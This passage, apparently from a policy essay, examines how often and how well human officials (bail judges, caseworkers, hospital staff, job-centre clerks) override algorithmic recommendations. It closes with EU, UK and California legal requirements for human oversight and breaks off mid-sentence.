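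1. Take all the defendants at or below a certain risk score, such as everyone the algorithm recommended releasing.
2. Work out what share of this group each judge released, and what share of those released went on to misconduct.
3. Plot the judges on a graph and draw a line through the points.
4. Extend the line to a release rate of 100%. At that point no judge has held anyone back, so the line gives the misconduct rate for the whole group, including the people judges actually detained.
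5. Repeat this for other cut-off scores, which gives the algorithm's misconduct rate at many different release rates.
6. Compare each judge with the algorithm at that judge's own release rate.

The algorithm recommended releasing about 84% of defendants, and the misconduct rate for that group was 13.8%. Suppose a judge released the same share of defendants, and 16% of them went on to misconduct. That judge's choices would have raised the misconduct rate by about 2 percentage points compared with following the algorithm.

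The last step separates judges' skill from their override threshold. A judge who agreed with the algorithm about which defendants were risky but wanted to detain more people would override it often and still match its misconduct rate. Judges do worse than the algorithm in this comparison only if they are worse at telling risky defendants from safe ones.

The extended line is the weak point. Without it, the share of judges who did worse than the algorithm could be anything from 0% to 98%, depending on what the detained defendants would have done. But the line didn't have to go far, because some judges released everyone with a low risk score. Even when the researchers extended it only as far as the most lenient judge and assumed the best or worst about the remaining defendants, at least 87% of judges did worse than the algorithm.

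### Worse than a lottery

In the main analysis, 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm. On average, the judges' choices raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points. Nearly 70% of the judges would have done better by deciding at random whom to release, though the margin of error runs from about 40% to almost all of them.

Of the people the judges released, 15.9% later committed misconduct. If the judges had released everyone, an estimated 14.7% would have. These figures imply that only about 9% of the people they detained would have committed misconduct if released. That number is very uncertain, and the detained may have been somewhat riskier than the released, but the judges clearly weren't good at picking out dangerous people.

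The algorithm was not hard to beat, either. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026) cites a review of six pretrial tools, which found that they gave a higher score to a defendant who later committed misconduct than to one who didn't between 64% and 73% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing.

A judge can do worse than chance only by responding to information in the wrong way, and Angelova and colleagues found examples of this. The weaker judges were more reluctant than the better ones to release people with no telephone number or an out-of-state address, though neither predicted misconduct particularly well. They were also more willing to release people about whom court staff had recorded a specific warning, even though those warnings did predict misconduct.

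Some of the bad decisions may not have been deliberate overrides. The study counts defendants as released if they paid their bail and as detained if they couldn't. If a judge set bail at $5,000 to keep a risky defendant in jail and a relative paid the deposit, the study would count that as a release. The report the judges read didn't include defendants' finances, and the weaker judges did particularly badly when they set money bail, so some of what looks like poor judgement about risk may have been wrong guesses about what defendants could pay.

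### What the better judges did differently

The remaining 10% of judges beat the algorithm. They also tended to produce smaller gaps than it would have between white and non-white defendants who were equally likely to commit misconduct. The table compares the judges most likely to have beaten the algorithm with the others.

| What the researchers compared | Better judges, relative to the others |
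|---|---|
| How often they overrode the algorithm | No clear difference |
| Experience, gender, race and politics | No clear difference |
| Former police officers | 25 percentage points less likely to be in the better group |
| Setting money bail | 10 points less likely |
| Requiring supervision before trial | 13 points more likely |
| Setting drug or alcohol conditions | 9 points more likely |

A supervisor could not have told the good judges from the bad ones by their override rates alone. The two groups also overrode the algorithm for defendants with similar scores and similar criminal records. They differed in how they used information the algorithm didn't have. In a survey that 28 of the judges answered, the better ones reported giving more weight to mental health, drug problems and money when deciding on bail, and less to demographic details, mainly race.

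The weaker judges also reacted to news that had nothing to do with the case in front of them. After police arrested a defendant who was awaiting trial and accused him or her of a new, serious violent crime, the weaker judges' release rate for unrelated defendants fell by 5.6 percentage points over the next four shifts, while the better judges' rate hardly moved. Across all the judges, release rates fell by 10 points for non-white defendants and by less than 1 point for white ones. Detaining more people didn't noticeably reduce misconduct among those released.

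Another person's crime is not a proper reason to detain someone, and it is worse if the judge holds it mainly against defendants of one race. These judges were probably unaware of the pattern and may have believed they were being careful. Bazelon divides people into the prejudiced and the conscientious, and these judges do not clearly fit either group.

The evidence that a tenth of judges beat the algorithm is weaker than the evidence that most did not. The margin of error on that 10% includes zero, and the judges who look best in any set of records have usually had some luck. But judges' performance was fairly consistent over time. Those who appeared to be 1 point worse than the algorithm in the first half of their cases were, on average, 0.7 points worse in the second half.

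The better judges may also have succeeded partly by changing defendants' behavior. A judge who orders treatment for a drug problem might prevent an arrest that both the judge and the algorithm would have predicted. That would be a benefit of human discretion, but a different one from spotting the algorithm's errors.

### A county where the judge did better than the score

A randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, was more favourable to human judgement. The county used the Public Safety Assessment, a tool that scores defendants on their age and criminal history and recommends either release on a signature or cash bail. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020) reports that the judge could accept, modify or ignore the recommendation. A court employee numbered the cases as they arrived, and the numbering determined, in effect at random, whether the judge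 saw the recommendation.

Ben-Michael and colleagues analysed interim data on 1,891 first arrests. The judge's decisions differed from the tool's recommendations in slightly more than 30% of cases, and agreement rose by 5.6 percentage points when the judge could see the recommendation. Seeing it did not clearly change how often the judge was wrong about who would commit a new crime, nor did it clearly improve the judge's overrides.

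Following the tool automatically would have imposed cash bail on substantially more people who would not have committed a crime if released than the judge did. The researchers found no clear difference in how often the tool and the judge would have released someone who then committed a crime.

The two studies made different comparisons, so they don't show that judges in Wisconsin are better. Angelova and colleagues compared each judge with an algorithm that released the same number of people, which tests skill alone. The Dane County comparison used the tool's recommendations as they stood, which were harsher than the judge's decisions. The judge may have been no better than the tool at ranking defendants by risk, but may have had a more sensible idea of how much risk justified cash bail.

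The conclusion also depends on how heavily each kind of error is weighted. If unnecessary bail and a new crime are equally bad, a judge should impose bail only on people who are more likely than not to offend. About a quarter of the cases in the data involved new crimes, so weighting the errors equally gives a lenient judge a built-in advantage over a strict tool. Someone who thinks a new crime is far worse than unnecessary bail might reasonably disagree about whether the judge or the tool did better.

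### Sharing the blame

Officials may follow a score because they find it convincing or because it protects them if things go wrong. A change in Kentucky's bail law made it possible to tell these two motives apart. Before June 2011, judges could already see whether a defendant was rated low, moderate or high risk. The legislature then recommended that they not set money bail for anyone at low or moderate risk. The risk calculation stayed the same, so the recommendation gave judges no new information about the defendant.

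The recommendation still had a large effect. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) estimates that it raised the number of lenient decisions by 30% to 40% for defendants just below the high-risk cut-off. This estimate accounts for judges who had not used the risk levels before the law required them to. Lenient decisions also rose by about 15 percentage points for people accused of minor offences who had no risk factors, even though judges could see without a score that these people were low risk.

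Albright's explanation is that judges are blamed mainly when someone they have released commits a crime. Albright told McKay (2025), in *Who decides?*, that after the change "some of the blame for a lenient choice may go to the legislature". The study couldn't observe judges' motives, though, and some judges may just have thought they should respect the legislature's wishes.

On either explanation, the Kentucky evidence supports Judge Leventhal's point about implied approval. The judges already knew they could waive money bail, yet official support for doing so changed their decisions. But a notice of authority differs from a recommendation because it doesn't favor a particular decision. A judge who follows a recommendation has someone to share the blame with, whereas one who reads "You may override it" and then releases a defendant despite a high risk score may feel more exposed than before.

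Concern about blame may also have influenced judges in Virginia. For sex offenders, the state introduced a tool that could only lengthen the recommended sentence, by raising the upper limit for people with high scores. Average sentences fell anyway. One possible explanation is that a low score gave judges a "political shield" that let them be more lenient, as Stevenson and Doleac (2019) suggest in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*. Many of the judges they interviewed said that releasing someone who reoffends is worse for them than jailing someone who would not have reoffended.

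Kentucky's judges became more lenient after the law changed, but this did not last. The Intercept (2020) reports that the share of people released without having to post bail rose by 13 percentage points in the following months, and that more than half of this rise had disappeared by the start of 2016. These figures come from Megan Stevenson's *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018), which found that judges had returned to their previous habits.

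Habit may not be the whole explanation. Stevenson also found that missed court dates and pretrial crime increased along with releases, so some judges may have returned to their earlier practices because they saw the harm from leniency. Either way, the first few months would have given a poor idea of the law's lasting effect.

In an earlier paper on Kentucky that De-Arteaga and colleagues summarise, Albright found that the gap in incarceration between Black and white defendants widened after the change, for two reasons. Judges in whiter counties followed the recommendations more often, and judges overrode lenient recommendations more often for Black defendants than for white ones. The difference between counties could widen the statewide gap even if every judge treated the defendants in their own court equally. The difference in overrides looks more like prejudice, unless the cases differed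 in ways the risk level didn't reflect. Stevenson found no effect on racial disparities in the same state, so it isn't settled whether the change widened the gap.

### Caseworkers and a faulty score

Child-protection workers in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, responded better to errors in their software. For more than a year after the county introduced its screening tool in August 2016, a fault caused some database searches to return zeros, as if parts of a family's history didn't exist. As a result, hotline workers saw some scores that were too low or too high, though most of the errors were small. De-Arteaga and colleagues later worked out what the scores should have been and checked whether the wrong ones had misled the workers.

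Workers often did not go along with scores that were too low. Among calls with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they sent an investigator to almost 60% of the families whose score should have been higher, compared with about 30% of the others. This seems to have been right, since investigators opened a case for more than half of the families they visited whose scores were too low, compared with 15% of the others they visited.

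Workers were worse at noticing scores that were too high, except among the "mandatory screen-in" calls, which they could drop only with a supervisor's approval. They investigated 66% of all calls with this label, but only 57% of those that were given it by mistake. So they overrode the label more often when it was wrong, even though needing approval gave them a reason not to override it.

That 9-point difference is modest, and most of the mistaken labels still led to an investigation. Some of those investigations may have been justified, since a family can need a visit without having one of the highest scores. Everyone worked under the same approval rule, so the figures can't show whether the rule stopped bad overrides, discouraged good ones or did neither.

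The study also set an easier test than the bail study. A worker could pass by agreeing with the score the software should have produced, even if that score poorly predicted what would happen to the child. Errors caused by missing records are also relatively easy to find, because workers could still open the records. These workers had learned the job before the tool arrived, whereas people who have only ever worked with a score might check the records less.

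Even so, the workers had more information than most of the bail judges. They had listened to the call, which the software hadn't used, and they could look up the family's history. The bail judges generally had only the report that contained the score and a few other details. Most of the good overrides in firms also relied on extra information of this kind.

Judges can also spot some faulty recommendations. In Maryland, officials sometimes made arithmetic mistakes when calculating the sentence that the state's guidelines recommended, and Bushway, Owens and Piehl (2012) used these mistakes to study how judges respond. According to De-Arteaga and colleagues, judges tended to discount mistakenly harsh recommendations but to follow mistakenly lenient ones for violent offences, so they seem to have corrected the errors they disliked.

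There is some evidence that caseworkers' overrides also make decisions fairer. In *Overriding (In)justice*, Riley (2024) cites research suggesting that these overrides may reduce racial disparities in child welfare, unlike overrides in bail decisions. After Allegheny County introduced its tool, the share of calls that led to an investigation fell slightly for Black children and rose slightly for white children. But De-Arteaga and colleagues concluded that the tool had not significantly changed disparities. They also found no sign that workers were more willing to override it for one race than for the other.

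### Overrides before the judge sees the score

Pretrial officers, who collect the information behind a risk score, can also recommend departing from it. In the mid-Atlantic city, they did so in about 8% of cases, with a supervisor's approval, and nearly always recommended something harsher. We would expect this from people who worry about blame, but officers may also have added warnings because the algorithm left out threats to a victim and signs of mental illness.

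The comparison of better and weaker judges showed that the officers' warnings predicted misconduct, so the officers knew something useful. But a defendant can be riskier than the score indicates and still be unlikely to miss court or commit a crime. The study doesn't report whether following the officers' recommendations would have improved the final decisions.

Officers can also influence a score without formally overriding it. Riley interviewed 74 people involved in pretrial work, most of them in Virginia, where an officer who overrides a recommendation must explain why to the court in writing. Many admitted to making less formal adjustments. The state's tool asks whether a defendant has a job, which the training defines as at least 20 hours of work a week. One officer didn't care whether the work was declared for tax, only whether it filled the person's time. That reading is sensible,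 but another officer could score the same defendant differently, and neither decision would be recorded as an override.

The clearest allegation of abuse in Riley's interviews concerns jail staff. Virginia's tool requires an interview, and correctional officers have to bring the defendant to it. Pretrial officers suspected that some correctional officers falsely reported that defendants had refused, to save themselves the trouble. Without an interview there is no score, and a public defender told Riley that courts hold a note about non-cooperation against the defendant. If the suspicion is right, these correctional officers influenced the outcome more than many formal overrides do, even though they had no authority to override anything.

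### Goals the score leaves out

Some overrides that look wrong may have served goals other than preventing misconduct, such as deterrence and retribution, which Dyevre and Shahvaroughi mention. This explanation is weaker for the mid-Atlantic city, because the law there allowed bail judges to consider only the risk of misconduct, so they weren't entitled to release a risky defendant out of sympathy. Angelova and colleagues also looked for signs of hidden goals. Most judges still did worse than the algorithm when the researchers gave more weight to serious crimes than to missed court dates, and when they looked separately at defendants of different races, ages and levels of education, and at more and less serious charges.

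These checks can't rule out every goal the judges might have had. But sympathy for defendants would explain only why judges released some risky people, not why weaker judges detained people for lacking a telephone or after someone else's violent crime.

The objection is much stronger in sentencing, because judges are supposed to consider blame and punishment as well as risk. In the early 2000s, Virginia introduced a second tool to identify people convicted of non-violent felonies who were low-risk and could be kept out of prison. Stevenson and Doleac found that the tool influenced sentences, but that judges followed fewer than half of its recommendations against prison or jail. They found no robust evidence that reoffending fell.

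This was partly because judges refused to treat young people as harshly as their scores implied. Young people reoffend more, so the tool gave them high scores, but courts have long regarded youth as a reason for leniency. After courts began using the tool, young defendants' chance of going to prison or jail rose by 4 percentage points relative to older defendants'. If judges had followed every recommendation, it would have risen by about 15 points.

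Many of these overrides were wrong when measured by reoffending, but the judges were applying an established sentencing principle that the tool ignored, so it would be unfair to call them misuse. They are also the closest that any of these officials came to jury nullification, since a judge could accept that a 19-year-old was likely to reoffend and still think prison too harsh. Stevenson and Doleac argue that earlier research exaggerated how often judges make mistakes because it treated such leniency as a failure to predict reoffending.

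The same judges used their discretion less defensibly in other cases. Racial disparities did not clearly increase across Virginia as a whole, but they did in the courts where the tool had the most influence, partly because judges there were more likely to be lenient to white defendants with high scores than to Black defendants with the same scores. Some of those cases may have differed in ways that the score didn't capture. But a judge who says that an override was an act of mercy, not a prediction, should be willing to let someone check whether defendants of both races received that mercy. If the reason was the defendant's youth, this would be easy to check, because every defendant's age is on file.

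## Why do some staff override constantly and others hardly ever?

Staff who know they may override a system can still differ enormously in how often they do it. Doctors dismiss most of the warnings that prescribing software gives them, while clerks in Polish job centres rarely changed the category that a program gave to an unemployed person. Both groups were allowed to override, so something else must explain the difference, such as the effort involved, the quality of the system or the fear of blame. Comparing these workplaces can make some explanations more plausible than others, but it can't measure a cause as an experiment would, because the staff weren't assigned to their jobs at random.

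### Two overrides in the same hospitals

Hospitals in central Norway offer an unusually good comparison because their staff had two ways to get past the same restriction. Hospitals normally limit which patient records an employee can open, often by job and department. But patients move between departments and their diagnoses change, so fixed limits sometimes shut out the people treating them. When it's unclear whether someone should have access, hospitals allow it because a doctor who can't see a record may harm the patient, whereas most safety-critical systems, such as railway signals, refuse it.

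The first way was a routine override, which let staff who met a limit give themselves access by choosing a reason from a list. The second was for real emergencies. Hystad (2014), in the Norwegian master's thesis *Tilgangsstyring av elektronisk pasientjournal*, explains that emergency access usually requires a reason and the user's password, opens only part of the record at a time, and expires after a while. By then, Norway's security code for health care also called for hospitals to follow up every use of emergency access as an incident.

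Rostad and Edsberg (2006), in *A Study of Access Control Requirements for Healthcare Systems*, examined the access logs and found the overrides "too frequent and widespread to be considered exceptions". In one month, about 43% of the 12,258 users made more than 295,000 routine overrides, an average of roughly 56 each, and opened about 54% of 99,352 patients' records this way. Emergency access was far rarer. Hystad gives monthly figures of 54,096 for the routine override and 67 for emergency access, which appear to count patients' records rather than separate uses.

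The two overrides gave similar power to largely the same people, yet staff opened about 800 times as many records with the routine override as with emergency access. The password, the extra steps and the prospect of a follow-up probably discouraged people from using emergency access. But emergencies are also much rarer than ordinary gaps in access, and the routine override already covered most of the cases in which staff might have used emergency access. If the hospitals had removed the routine override, emergency use would surely have risen sharply.

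Most of the 295,000 overrides were probably for ordinary work that the limits didn't allow for. Rostad later recommended expanding the list of reasons to include referrals, outpatient visits, calls from relatives, and patients who were on the ward but hadn't been correctly registered there. Hystad cites a survey of 395 doctors, medical secretaries and radiographers in which 26.5% said that a lack of access had kept them from doing part of their job.

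A hospital can therefore reduce its override rate by loosening its limits on access. One hospital trust in southern Norway gave staff wider access than it had originally wanted, partly because they found frequent overriding cumbersome. Staff no longer needed to override as often but could read at least as much as before. Someone comparing the trust's override rates before and after the change might have concluded that its staff had become more restrained.

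### How often is there anything to override?

The low use of emergency access in Australia may reflect how rarely staff needed it rather than their restraint. My Health Record is a national system that gives doctors and pharmacists a summary of a patient's health information. Patients can lock the whole record or individual documents with a code. Staff can override the lock if there is a serious threat to someone's life, health or safety and they can't reasonably get the patient's consent, or if there is a serious threat to the public.

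Australia's national auditor, ANAO, reported in 2019 that emergency access made up only about 0.1% of all uses of the system. But patients had put a code on only about 0.1% of records, so staff rarely came across a locked one. The patient had restricted the record in only 8.2% of the cases where staff used emergency access, so although staff rarely used the power, they mostly used it when there was nothing to override.

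*Handling of personal information emergency access in the My Health Record system*, a 2024 assessment by Australia's privacy regulator, the OAIC, found that this confusion continued. The regulator surveyed 300 general practices and pharmacies that had used emergency access in 2022, and 272 replied. More than 63% chose no reason that fitted the emergency rule. This figure overstates the problem because it includes the nearly one-third of respondents who said their organisation didn't use the function. Just 5% gave only reasons that the law doesn't allow. Many of the others cited the patient's consent, which can make it lawful to open a record but doesn't make the situation an emergency.

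These percentages describe organisations, not individual uses. They also rely on self-reports, and an organisation can't reliably explain why it used an override if it doesn't know that it did. Of those that answered the question, 65% said they had not used emergency access that year, although the system's logs showed that they had.

Medication alerts are the opposite case, because doctors constantly have something to override. In the hospital sample described earlier, only 7.3% of alerts were clinically relevant. A doctor who followed every relevant alert and dismissed all the others would override nearly 93% of them. Researchers have found override rates from 46% to 96%, so a rate near the top of that range could in principle come from excellent judgement.

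False alarms explain only some of the overrides, though. In the review by Poly and colleagues, doctors dismissed allergy alerts and kidney-dose alerts at similar rates, but reviewers approved almost all of the allergy overrides and fewer than a third of the kidney-dose overrides. Multiplying each override rate by the share that reviewers approved shows that doctors rightly dismissed about 80% of all allergy alerts. They rightly dismissed about 23% of all kidney-dose alerts and wrongly dismissed about 55%.

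If doctors had responded only to the quality of each alert, they would have dismissed far fewer of the kidney warnings. One plausible explanation is that doctors who see useless alerts of one kind learn to dismiss other kinds too, since the boxes look alike and need the same click. *Learning from Disagreement* cites research that links this "alert fatigue" to workload and repeated exposure. But the two figures come from different studies, whose reviewers may have had different standards, so the contrast is only suggestive.

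| Override | How often staff used it | Share judged appropriate | Basis for the judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine access, Norwegian hospitals | More than 295,000 times in a month | Unknown | Too many overrides, with reasons too vague to audit |
| Emergency access, Australia | About 0.1% of all accesses | 8.2% | Whether the patient had restricted the record |
| Allergy alerts, inpatients | 83% of alerts | 96.5% | Reviewers' judgement |
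| Kidney-dose alerts | 78.2% of alerts | 29.4% | Reviewers' judgement |

The last column matters as much as the one before it. The Australian auditor checked only whether there was a lock, which is easy to establish but doesn't show whether there was an emergency. Some of the 8.2% may have been snooping, and some of the rest may have been real emergencies in which a hurried doctor pressed the wrong button. The alert reviewers judged whether the doctor had made a good decision, which is harder, and experts can disagree about it.

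### The easier option

People usually took whichever option involved less work. A doctor can override an alert with one click, but accepting it may mean choosing another drug or dose. A Norwegian nurse who respected an access limit instead of overriding it might have had to find a colleague with the right permissions, or treat the patient without the record.

In Polish job centres, it was easier for staff to agree with a computer program than to override it. From 2014 to 2019, the program advised them on how to sort unemployed people into three groups, called profiles, which determined the help they could get. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Mazur (2025), in *Politics and algorithmic articulation of law*, describe it as a simple set of rules. A clerk interviewed the person, entered the answers and received a profile. One question, about the main obstacle to returning to work, had 22 preset answers.

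The program put 2% of people in the first profile, 65% in the second and 33% in the third, according to the Berlin research institute HIIG. *Changing social citizenship through information technology* reports that the third profile shut people out of most of the programmes on offer. Clerks could accept a profile with no extra work. They could also change it if they thought the program had misjudged someone, but HIIG notes that the rules made this difficult.

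Clerks who accept nearly every result may see that a profile is wrong but not think it worth fighting the rules, even though from the outside this looks like automation bias. *How context matters* (2025), a study of oversight in welfare offices that draws on the Polish case, argues that earlier research paid too much attention to the limits of human thinking. It groups the other influences by whether they come from policy, the organisation, the profession or the technology.

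Getting someone's profile changed might not have achieved much either. In 2011, before the program arrived, fewer than 13% of registered unemployed people received any training, subsidised work or other active help from job centres. Someone moved into a better profile would often have joined a longer queue for help. The clerks may have rarely overridden the program because they had so little to offer, rather than because they trusted it.

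Their official override rate may also understate how often they used their own judgement. *Changing social citizenship through information technology* argues that clerks needed a lot of discretion to use the program at all. If someone answered a question with "I look after my mother and I have no car", the clerk had to choose one of the two answers to enter, and that choice could change the profile without being recorded as an override. Pretrial officers in Virginia had similar freedom when they decided what counted as a job. AlgorithmWatch's *Poland* reports that some unemployed people also learned to influence the result after a campaign group forced the government to reveal the questions and the scoring.

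Effort also helps to explain why time pressure has opposite effects in different workplaces. Busy people probably choose whichever option is quicker. Hospital doctors are busy and override a great deal, while clerks in understaffed Polish job centres overrode very little. It would be hard to explain both groups if time pressure always made people careless about a system's advice, or always made them obey it.

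Stop-work authority is an extreme case of an override that takes effort. Companies in industries such as oil and construction explicitly tell workers that any of them may halt a job they think is unsafe, and often promise that nobody will suffer for doing so. But a worker who halts a job stops everyone else's work too, in front of colleagues and a supervisor with a schedule to meet. The evidence from hospitals and job centres suggests that workers will hesitate even when they are worried and know they may stop the job. A low number of stoppages would not prove this, though, because the site might also be safe.

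### Having to give a reason

The Norwegian hospitals required staff to give a reason for every routine override, but this did little to reduce overriding. At Rikshospitalet, a large hospital in Oslo, routine overrides accounted for about 15% of the documents that staff opened, and a third of the heaviest users did not consciously choose a reason from the list. Researchers interviewed 17 people there who overrode often. About half called the process irritating, and the other half said you get used to it.

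Hystad asked a panel of hospital staff to name and rank their problems with a later Norwegian system. They complained that overriding took too many keystrokes, that people could pick the wrong reason and that nobody had said when to add a written explanation. They also said that having to override made them feel mistrusted and watched, as if they were doing something illegal. Staff at the same trust overrode anyway, presumably because their patients needed treatment.

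Being watched did affect some people, though not always for the better. Hystad cites two Norwegian surveys that asked health workers whether they had ever read a record without a professional reason, and whether knowing that the system logs every access had stopped them from reading something they should have read.

| Survey | Had read a record without a professional reason | Had held back from something they should have read |
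|---|---|---|
| 395 doctors, medical secretaries and radiographers | 17.6% | 5.1% |
| 264 staff at Oslo University Hospital | 13.6% | 14.7% |

So logging had not prevented abuse, and in Oslo it had led about as many people to underuse their access as had admitted to abusing it. The surveys covered all reading of records, not just overrides, and their questions were worded differently. People may also be more willing to admit to excessive caution than to snooping, so the true balance could be different. Still, the surveys suggest that logging can fail to stop a curious employee while scaring off a conscientious one. Judge Bazelon feared that judges' silence would affect jurors in a similar way.

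Employees who opened records out of curiosity had little reason to fear being caught. Rostad and Edsberg concluded that the log was too large, and the reasons recorded in it too uninformative, to audit for misuse. An Oslo pilot project later used software to look for suspicious patterns in about 7.3 million record openings. It gave 150 of them an especially high score, and managers followed up 29. Abuse may be rarer than the surveys suggest, but 29 cases seems very few for a hospital where more than one employee in eight admitted to snooping at some point.

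In Australia, the agency that runs My Health Record asked for a written explanation of every emergency access. Some organisations never answered, and some answers pointed to a possible breach of the law. By the time of the 2019 audit, the agency had not reported any of these cases to the privacy regulator. In the regulator's survey, fewer than 13% of clinics and pharmacies checked their access logs.

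Requiring staff to give a reason for an override restrains them more when someone reads the reasons. The American Medical Association describes a "break-the-glass" function that hospitals can ask their software suppliers to turn on. It requires users to prove their identity again and give a specific reason, and a designated member of staff then tracks each access. One person could do that for the 67 records that Norwegian staff opened with emergency access in a month, but checking all 295,000 routine overrides in the same time would mean reviewing about 400 an hour, day and night.

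### Who gets the blame

Fear of blame can push people towards overriding as well as away from it. A Norwegian doctor who didn't open a record and missed a dangerous allergy would have had to explain why, but if the same doctor opened a record unnecessarily, probably no one would have noticed. Opening the record was therefore safer for the doctor, whether or not the patient would have wanted it opened.

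In Poland, by contrast, unemployed people could not challenge the computer's decision or demand that a human intervene, AlgorithmWatch reports. Clerks therefore heard no appeals when they accepted a wrong profile, but they became personally responsible for any change they made. They had no equivalent of the defence lawyers who Diamond hoped would prompt jurors to think again.

Prisons in Catalonia use a tool called RisCanvi to estimate the risk that a prisoner will reoffend, and police in Spain use one called VioGén to estimate the risk of further domestic violence. If these officials worry about blame as judges do, we should expect them to override mostly toward caution, like the pretrial officers in the mid-Atlantic city.

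Blame is harder to study than effort because its effect depends on what people expect to happen. Researchers can easily count the clicks an override takes, but a clerk who fears a supervisor's reaction may never test whether the fear is justified. The Norwegian and Australian logs don't show what staff thought would happen to them.

Confidence probably matters too, and could explain why people in the same workplace behave so differently. *Learning from Disagreement* describes three hypothetical clinicians who receive the same recommendation to start a patient on a heart drug. An experienced doctor checks the patient's test results and accepts it. A nurse practitioner who has never started anyone on the drug rejects the recommendation and refers the patient to a cardiologist, though he doesn't dispute the evidence. A third clinician, also early in her career, accepts it because she accepts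 95% of the system's recommendations.

The second and third clinicians are both inexperienced, but one overrides the AI and the other obeys it. Training might make the nurse practitioner override less and his colleague override more, so the average override rate might stay the same even as both became better overseers. According to the paper, payment can also influence the decision, since a clinic that charges for each visit earns money from a referral.

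### Following colleagues

Staff may also override because everyone around them does. Heavy users at Rikshospitalet said you get used to it, and a new colleague would presumably pick up the habit quickly. In interviews at a Swedish university hospital, 40 of 41 people said colleagues had read confidential information improperly. Someone who hears that everybody does it may feel less guilty about looking at a neighbour's file.

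Imitation is the least certain of the explanations. If a whole ward overrides constantly, the staff may be copying one another, or they may be facing the same badly set limit. The Swedish figure doesn't help much, because the 40 people could have been thinking of the same notorious colleague. A better test would follow employees who move to another team but keep the same job and the same kind of patients. If their override rates moved towards those of their new colleagues, imitation would be more convincing.

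The influence of colleagues can't explain the Norwegian hospitals' two override rates on its own, either. The same teams that made routine overrides all day rarely used emergency access. Even if staff were copying one another, something else must have led them to use emergency access so little, such as the extra steps it required or its narrower purpose.

### Knowing about the power

Whether staff know they can override therefore explains very little of the difference between these workplaces, and is not enough to predict either overuse or restraint. Norwegian staff who knew they could override opened tens of thousands of patients' records in a month by one route and a few dozen by another. Doctors dismissed good alerts almost as readily as bad ones, and Polish clerks left the program's results unchanged even though its official role was only to advise them.

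A notice may still have an effect. Everyone in these comparisons was supposed to know already that they could override, so the comparisons can't show what happens when people find out. Some may not have known, however. Australian staff who used emergency access on records that had no lock may not have understood what the function was for, particularly since it could appear in their software as a button, a checkbox or an item in a list. Fewer than half of the organisations in the regulator's survey trained their staff to use it.

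The effect of a notice probably depends on what else stops staff from overriding. Adding "You may override this profile" to a Polish clerk's screen would not have made the profile easier to change, created more places on training courses or given the unemployed person a right to complain. In an office where overriding takes one click and saves an hour, doubt about whether it is allowed may be the main reason staff don't do it, and a notice would remove that doubt.

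On the Colorado caseworkers' screen, dropping a report with a high score saves the agency an investigation, while overruling a low score creates one. If effort matters there as much as it seems to in hospitals and job centres, the same notice would encourage the first kind of override more than the second, even though its wording favours neither. The risk of blame would discourage teams from dropping high-scoring reports, because the mistake would be highly visible if a child later came to harm.

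## What must overseers be told, and what keeps the power within bounds?

As of December 2026, the main rules in the European Union, the United Kingdom and California require that certain overseers have the power to override an AI system, but none expressly requires anyone to tell overseers that they may use it.

### Holding the power and hearing about it

The EU's AI Act places duties both on the companies that supply "high-risk" AI systems, such as software that filters job applications, and on the organisations that use them. The European Commission's *Article 14* requires suppliers to let overseers "disregard, override or reverse" a system's output in any particular situation, and halt the system with a stop button or something similar. The European Commission's *Article 26* requires the organisation using the system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority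 and support. Parliament and the member states amended the Act in July 2026 but left the wording of that requirement unchanged, as the consolidated text in Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers* shows.

The Act says that overseers must be "enabled" to override a system, and someone who doesn't know that they may do so is hardly enabled. A court might therefore decide that the Act implicitly requires telling them. The drafters didn't state that requirement, though they did write that overseers must be able to remain aware of automation bias. They wrote nothing similar about overriding too much, which was the problem at the vending-machine company and probably at Zara.

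These duties don't apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the July amendment postponed most of them, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* now gives start dates of 2 December 2027 for systems used in listed areas, including recruitment, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

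European data-protection law, which is already in force, applies a different test: whether a human really took part in the decision. It restricts important decisions about people that a computer makes alone. When someone asks for a human to step in, the reviewer must have the "authority and capability to change the decision", according to European Data Protection Board guidance quoted by the ICO. That wording doesn't cover whether the reviewer has been told about this authority.

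Since 5 February 2026, the UK's version of the rule has made fully automated decisions easier to use, as long as organisations provide safeguards (Erskine-Fox, *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*). A decision now counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it, a phrase also used in the law enforcement part of the Data Protection Act (*Automated individual decision-making*, 2018). The ICO released detailed draft guidance on the change, *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026), for consultation on 31 March. In its recruitment report, *Meaningful human involvement*, the regulator asks whether a person can influence the decision before it takes effect and has the "authority, discretion and competence to alter it".

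The closest thing to a duty to tell overseers about their power is 2019 advice from a regulator, the ICO, which lacks the force of a statute. In a blog post, the ICO said reviewers should have the authority to override and be confident that nobody will penalise them for using it, according to Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision-making* (2019). Reviewers can't have that confidence unless they know they have the power.

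California's privacy agency has finalised rules for technology that replaces or "substantially" replaces human judgement in significant decisions, as CPPA's *FSOR Appendix B* explains. A business stays outside them if a person is properly involved. The law firm Kegler Brown lists three conditions:

- The reviewer knows how to interpret and use the output.
- The reviewer analyses the output along with any other relevant information.
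- The reviewer has the authority to make or change the decision on that basis.

The first condition concerns what reviewers know about the system's output, not whether they know they can override it. An article in the National Law Review says that reviewers need "explicit authority", which would come close to requiring telling them they have it, but this seems to be the lawyers' interpretation. Lowenstein Sandler's *Automated Decision-Making Under the Microscope* quotes the agency's similar wording on appeals, which mentions only "the authority to change the decision".

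Unlike European suppliers of high-risk systems, California businesses therefore have a reason to tell reviewers that they may override the system. An on-screen message helps prove that the reviewer had authority, and proper human involvement exempts the business from the rules altogether. The AI Act has no such exemption. The Commission's draft guidelines state that human involvement "has no effect on the classification of the system as high-risk", according to Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system* (2026).

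### Ben Green's objection

A notice that mainly serves to satisfy a regulator is close to what worries Ben Green, then at the University of Michigan. For Green (2022), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, the trouble starts with an assumption that nobody had checked, that people can do the overseeing. He examined 41 policy documents, of which 23 were laws or bills, 8 were official guidance and 10 concerned two disputed kinds of American risk tool, including the one in Allegheny County. He made two criticisms:

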